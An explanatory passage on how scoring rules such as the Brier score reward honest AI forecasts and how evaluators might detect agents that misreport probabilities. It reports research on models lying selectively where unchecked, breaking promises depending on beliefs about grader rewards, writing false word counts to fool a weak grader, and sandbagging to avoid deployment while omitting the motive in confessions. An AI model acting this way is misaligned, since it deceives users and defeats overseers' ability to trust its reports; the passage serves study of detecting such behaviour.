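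If the organizer can pay everyone, it can preserve the incentive for honesty by paying each forecaster its own score minus the average of the others' scores. This works because a forecaster can't change the others' scores by changing its own report. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes this method, and Hudson's joint scores use the same subtraction.

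With a single prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice in every case unless the choice of winner is partly random. They propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two forecasters and one event, a forecaster's chance of winning is

½ + ½ × (rival's Brier penalty − own Brier penalty)

In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it is honest and a 49.4% chance if it reports 0.95. But the winner of a single lottery depends almost entirely on luck, so the version for contests with many independent events uses a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%.

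### Caution

Dislike of risk has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster receives one dollar minus its Brier penalty, and believes an event has a 90% chance. Reporting 90% earns it 99 cents if the event happens and 19 cents if it does not. Reporting a less extreme number earns it slightly less in the likely case and more in the unlikely one. A forecaster who values money by its square root, so that four times as much money is worth only twice as much, does best by reporting about 83%. If it believes the chance is 70%, it does best by reporting about 65%. A forecaster who cares only about the worst case always reports 50%, which guarantees 75 cents.

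These reports make a forecaster look underconfident even if its beliefs are perfectly calibrated. The effect is smaller when the payment depends on the average score over many independent predictions, because good and bad luck then partly cancel out.

The distortion disappears if the score determines the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of how much money it receives. The forecaster wins with a probability of 1 minus its Brier penalty. Whatever its attitude to risk, it prefers a higher chance of winning, and an honest report gives it the highest chance. Witkowski and colleagues credit Karni, Lambert, and Hossain and Okui with earlier uses of lotteries for this purpose, and their own contests have the same advantage.

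## Can a dishonest agent keep a good score, and what would expose it?

A dishonest agent can keep a good Brier score if it lies rarely, lies where nobody will check, or states good probabilities that it doesn't believe. An evaluator can look for such lies by comparing the agent's reports with its other forecasts, its decisions or its internal states. These tests find real discrepancies, but they can also flag honest agents and miss careful liars.

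### Honest or dishonest, good score or bad

| | Good score | Bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | An agent studies each question, reports what it concludes and is mostly right. | An agent sincerely gives 90% to events that happen half the time. |
| Dishonest | An agent thinks the market prices are wrong but copies them anyway. | An agent knows that it has a 50% chance of success and says 90% to impress its user. |

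The two agents with bad scores both average 0.41. They report the same number about events that happen equally often, so nobody could tell from their records which one was lying. The market copier is just as hard to identify, because an agent that trusts the market would submit the same prices.

A dishonest agent can get a better score by copying the market price than by reporting its own belief. Suppose the market correctly gives an event a 60% chance and the agent believes 90%. Copying the price scores 0.24 on average, and reporting 90% scores 0.33. The agent expects 0.18 for copying and 0.09 for honesty, so it wouldn't copy to improve its score. It might still copy to avoid standing out. But an agent that reports the market price may also believe it, as many sensible forecasters do.

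### One lie among many truths

Evans and colleagues describe a system that gives 90% to ten statements, nine of them clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but it leaves listeners slightly misled about the nine truths and badly misled about the falsehood, which it can choose for its effect. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who wins trust by being extremely truthful and then tells one high-stakes lie.

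The lie worsens the system's Brier score to 0.09, from the 0 it would have scored by reporting what it knew. But a system that could not tell which of the ten statements was false would also score 0.09 by honestly reporting 90% for each. An evaluator therefore can't call the 90% a lie without knowing what the system knew.

A single lie is harder to detect when the events are uncertain. Suppose an agent makes 200 independent predictions and correctly believes that each event has a 90% chance. If it reports 0.2 for one of them, that prediction's expected penalty rises by 0.7², or 0.49, but the expected average rises by only 0.00245. The standard error of the average is about 0.017, about seven times that increase, because the penalty for a report of 0.9 is 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not.

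The entry itself proves little either. The event will probably happen, and the agent will receive a penalty of 0.64, but events that really have a 20% chance also happen one time in five.

| Number of predictions | Effect of one lie on the expected score | Standard error | Lies needed for an effect of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0098 | 0.034 | 7 |
| 200 | 0.00245 | 0.017 | 14 |
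| 2,000 | 0.000245 | 0.005 | 44 |

A longer record makes a single lie harder to detect but habitual lying easier to detect. The agent can lie in about 7% of 200 predictions without being caught, but in only about 2% of 2,000.

### What a long, good record rules out

For an agent that knows the answers, a good score puts a firm limit on large misreports. Its penalty on each question is then the square of its misstatement. If its average score is B, the share of predictions that it misstated by at least d cannot be more than

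B / d²

An agent with a Brier score of 0.02 misstated at most 8% of its predictions by 50 percentage points or more. An agent that regularly claims a 90% chance of success on tasks it knows it will fail cannot reach that score on a complete record of those tasks.

The limit is useful only when the score is very low. At 0.17, up to 68% of the predictions could be off by 50 percentage points or more. The argument also fails if the agent doesn't know the answers, because ignorance and lying then both add to the score. An honest agent could score 0.17 on hard questions, and so could an agent that knew every answer and misstated each one by 41 percentage points.

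The record also has to include questions on which the agent could gain by lying. A thousand forecasts of football matches provide little evidence about whether an agent admits that its own code is broken.

Rare lies take a lot of checking to find. Evans and colleagues point out that finding falsehoods that occur once in 1,000 answers takes thousands of test inputs. An auditor would need about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to recognize it as false when it appeared.

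### Predictions that nobody can check

A lie about a question that never resolves doesn't affect the agent's Brier score. If the agent can tell which questions will stay open, it can lie on those, be honest on the rest, and get the same score as if it had been honest on all of them.

Forecasts about the distant future are hard to score. Developers can test a model on recent events that happened after its training data ended, but *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, which builds and tests forecasting agents, explains why this doesn't work for ten-year forecasts. The test would have to start ten years ago, and every current model has already learned what happened since. FutureSearch concludes that grading such forecasts means waiting ten years.

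Evans and colleagues describe a similar problem with systems that understand a topic better than their evaluators do. If the evaluators penalize claims they can't verify, users can't benefit from the system's knowledge, but if they accept such claims, the system can lie freely. Training a system to be truthful on questions people can check might make it truthful on the others too, but Evans and colleagues consider this very uncertain.

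They suggest asking follow-up questions that do have answers, such as whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day, or whether an independent auditing firm would judge the conversation misleading. An agent could attach a probability to each such question, and the auditors could settle a random sample of them. Any of the agent's predictions could then affect its score, although the score would measure how well it predicts the auditors, who can be wrong.

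Recalibration can also hide lies on questions that do resolve, if the developer publishes only the recalibrated forecasts. Suppose an agent correctly believes that each event in a set has a 90% chance of happening, but reports 10%. Its raw score is 0.73, but its recalibrated score is 0.09, the same as if it had honestly reported 90%. The record should therefore include the agent's original forecasts.

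### Agents that behave differently when they expect a score

An agent may report honestly only because it expects someone to score the report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model's behavior depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The tests used early and late checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

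The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The conflict mattered because a model that learned only that graders prefer honesty might infer that users and leaders prefer it too, and nobody could tell whose preferences guided its behavior.

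In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of broken promises fell from 24% at the early checkpoint to 9% at the late one. An evaluator who tested both checkpoints only in that condition might have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

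The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern when the model had to choose between falsifying regulatory reports and suffering a penalty. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. But both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than the individual percentages.

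This experiment did not involve probabilities, but it suggests a problem for any record of predictions. An agent that wants to please a grader using the Brier score will report what it believes, because that gives it the best expected score. Its record will be good and its reports honest. But the agent expected every prediction in the record to be scored, so the record can't show what it tells a user when it expects no score.

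Evans and colleagues warn that a system could be truthful with automated testers but lie to real people if the testers behave differently from real people. They suggest that evaluators also check a system's first few hundred real conversations, with the users' consent.

### Does training on the Brier score spread to other behavior?

If Brier training made models more honest in general, unscored predictions would be less of a worry. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study on the forum LessWrong, offers some evidence on this, although it studies truth-seeking rather than honesty. It calls a model truth-seeking if the model can challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. In the study's example, a chatbot in 1543 that rejects Copernicus because it trusts the Pope is honest but not truth-seeking.

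The study lists seven ways to fail at this, including confirmation bias, sycophancy, inconsistent beliefs and caring too much about not giving offense. In the study, training a model on forecasting questions with the Brier score as the reward improved its calibration and resolution. The model also became somewhat less inclined to put acceptability ahead of the evidence, and training on forecasting accuracy improved consistency within forecasting.

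Across the training methods in the study, however, about half of the tests on other aspects or subjects showed no improvement or a decline. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, but it gives little support to the idea that a model trained to forecast well will become candid about everything else.

### Do the agent's forecasts fit together?

A lie about one question can conflict with the agent's answers to others. Suppose an agent believes that two companies have a 90% chance of merging but reports 20%. If it also reports a 60% chance that the merged company will choose a new headquarters by June, the two reports are inconsistent, because the merged company can't choose a headquarters unless the merger happens. To stay consistent, the agent would have to misreport every related question, which would further worsen its expected score.

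*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested rules of this kind and found that some violations correlated strongly with Brier scores. FutureSearch reports that the best current agents rarely break such rules outright, and it looks for subtler problems. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia invades Austria. These numbers are logically possible, but they imply that if Russia invades any European country other than Ukraine, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

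FutureSearch had an AI reviewer read each agent's forecasts in date order and correct any that were inconsistent with one another. It measured an agent's incoherence as the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer moved its forecasts per question, and compared this with Brier scores for nine agents on 1,430 resolved questions. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 had the lowest incoherence, 0.96 points, and the best Brier score, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest incoherence, 2.04 points, and the worst Brier score.

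The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85. Coherence separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence, compared with 22 for Brier scores, although the reviewer never saw an outcome. The repairs also improved all nine Brier scores, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, but only four improvements were statistically significant.

The measure could therefore help with questions that never resolve. It is much weaker evidence of honesty, because FutureSearch compared it with accuracy and did not test any lying agents. FutureSearch notes that an agent that always says 50% would be perfectly consistent but useless. An agent that copied its forecasts from a coherent source would also pass, and so would one that told a consistent false story. FutureSearch argues that such a story takes effort, because each forecast must look reasonable while all of them are wrong in a coordinated way. A false story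 is therefore unlikely to be coherent by accident, but a capable liar might make the effort.

### Does the report match the agent's decisions?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities an agent states match the beliefs its actions reveal. Their test doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. They gave four AI models descriptions of patients and asked each for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

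If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about whether a patient has the disease, its diagnosis should not help predict the disease any further. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to every patient in two groups but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model had information that its stated probabilities left out.

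The models' decisions contained extra information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. For Llama-4 Scout, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the disease by 15% on average. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the reduction was 5%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not solve the problem, because it can't separate patients to whom the model gave the same probability.

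A failure does not prove that the model was concealing something. The report and the decision came from separate conversations, and a model's answers vary between conversations. If both are noisy expressions of the same belief, the decision will add some information even when the report is sincere.

Yamin and colleagues also repeated the probability question after telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error. A model that usually shades its reports might then change its answer. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, and Llama's changed more. But telling a model about a score doesn't give it a real incentive, as the researchers acknowledge, so an unchanged answer is only weak evidence of honesty.

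Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, extended the comparison to 16 versions of each question. Their cases came from kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and social science experiments. Some versions described the same choice in different ways. For example, a model should act when the probability is above one third if

- the instructions set a threshold of one third,
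- missing a real case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or
- acting is a bet that wins two points or loses one.

The strongest models switched from not acting to acting at close to the right probability in every version. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power that the researchers could get from all the other answers combined. This is good evidence that the stated number reflects something that also guides the model's choices.

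The belief that a model reports is not always stable. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times before asking for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which reasoning text it had happened to write. An honest report may therefore express a belief that the model has just formed and would not form again.

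Bets can also reveal confidence when nobody asks for a probability. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked fictional coins on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by small bets were much less reliable.

A careful liar can pass all these comparisons by acting as if the lie were true. Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests does not rule out deliberate deception. In a test with fictional patients or coins, the agent loses nothing by acting on the lie. Decisions with real consequences would be a stronger test, because the agent would have to accept a worse result to protect its lie.

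### Does it match repeated answers or internal signals?

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 answers per question from three open models. The share of answers that agreed with the model's main answer correlated strongly with the chance that the main answer was right, though it generally overestimated that chance. It also tracked correctness better than the models' stated confidence did.

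*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in a small study of two models and 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three additional answers. All three additional answers matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

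A model can give unanimous answers because it repeats the same misconception or the same lie every time. If it holds a misconception but states 60% because it has reason to doubt itself, that figure conflicts with its unanimous answers but may be more accurate than the 100% they imply. Small gaps between stated confidence and agreement among answers are weak evidence of dishonesty, since Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the confidence question changed the stated number by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

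Researchers with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while processing text. Most recent work finds that probes predict whether an answer is correct better than the model's stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found this in all three domains it tested, with the probes' AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher on factual recall and logical reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, while probes on the same questions can partly tell correct answers from wrong ones.

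In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the most relevant study for a record of forecasts, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict real events. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were right 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.093, while a probe that read its internal activations had a lower error of 0.044.

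The researchers trained the probe on thousands of resolved forecasts, so its estimates reflected how often the model is right. The model's stated confidence had no such correction. The probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Ordinary recalibration might have produced much of the same improvement, so the result does not show that the model knew it was right 70% of the time when it stated 93%.

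A mathematics test in the same study supports this reading. In a model already trained for calibration, recalibrated stated confidence had a better ECE than a probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

Better discrimination is stronger evidence that a model has information it doesn't report, because recalibration can't improve discrimination. In the mathematics test, the probe's AUROC was 0.929 and the best alternative's was 0.865. On forecasts by GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers had not trained to forecast, the probe's AUROC was 0.783 and the stated confidence's was 0.691. The advantage remained after they removed attempts in which the text the probe analyzed already revealed a probability.

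Even so, information inside a model isn't necessarily a belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that training a probe on correct answers brings in outside information, so its output is hard to interpret as the model's own opinion. The probe may find a pattern that the model never uses. The evidence that models fail to express their internal confidence is fairly consistent, but it fits poor self-knowledge at least as well as lying. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models and found only a weak connection on average between stated and internal confidence. The gap was often larger in models trained to follow instructions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) suggests one reason. In its experiments, stated confidence depended on whether the final answer looked plausible, while a probe could detect that the model was working from corrupted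 input.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether a forecasting model's written reasoning shows what influenced its forecast, by removing one news article at a time from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the reasoning did not change beyond its usual variation. In 79% of those cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. A probe can therefore help an auditor find influences that the agent didn't mention, though the agent may not have been aware of them.

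Developers can also use internal signals to correct the reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal signal of accuracy and steers its stated confidence to match. This could make the reports more useful, but the developer could no longer treat agreement between the signal and the stated confidence as independent evidence of honesty.

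### Can an agent learn to confess?

The most direct test is to ask the agent whether its report was honest, but without special training, models are bad at describing their own conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behavior had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, and that the models understated how often they would cause harm.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train for this. After answering, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats can keep the reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

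OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. How reassuring that is depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its failures, but if it misbehaved in a tenth, it failed to confess to 44%. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

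Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that cheats on its task may still confess honestly, because the truth is usually easier to defend. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. Once it has cheated, it can show the grader exactly how. If this evidence convinces the grader more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than a denial that works half the time.

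An OpenAI experiment supports the argument. A model was asked to write letters with a fixed number of words in each sentence, and a weak grader that counted badly scored them. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the grader increasingly missed its failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

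OpenAI's experiments with confessions covered broken instructions, hacking, hallucinations and scheming, where an evaluator can usually compare the confession with what the model did. Misreported probabilities would be harder to check. A model that fooled a test can point to the code that did it, but if a model believed 70% and wrote 90%, the grader would have little besides the model's word.

Barak and colleagues also found that models' confessions can leave out motives. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, models had reason to believe that a score above 50% would prevent their deployment. Confessions in this test appeared to get worse after training. Many models admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say they had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what they did not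 think to ask.

Confessions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in response to at most 2.5% of them. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often a model confesses when it has done nothing wrong.

Confessions are graded too, so a model like the late o3 checkpoint might confess honestly because it believes the grader rewards honesty, and stop if that belief changed. Evaluators could test this with Højmark and colleagues' method, by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and comparing their confessions.
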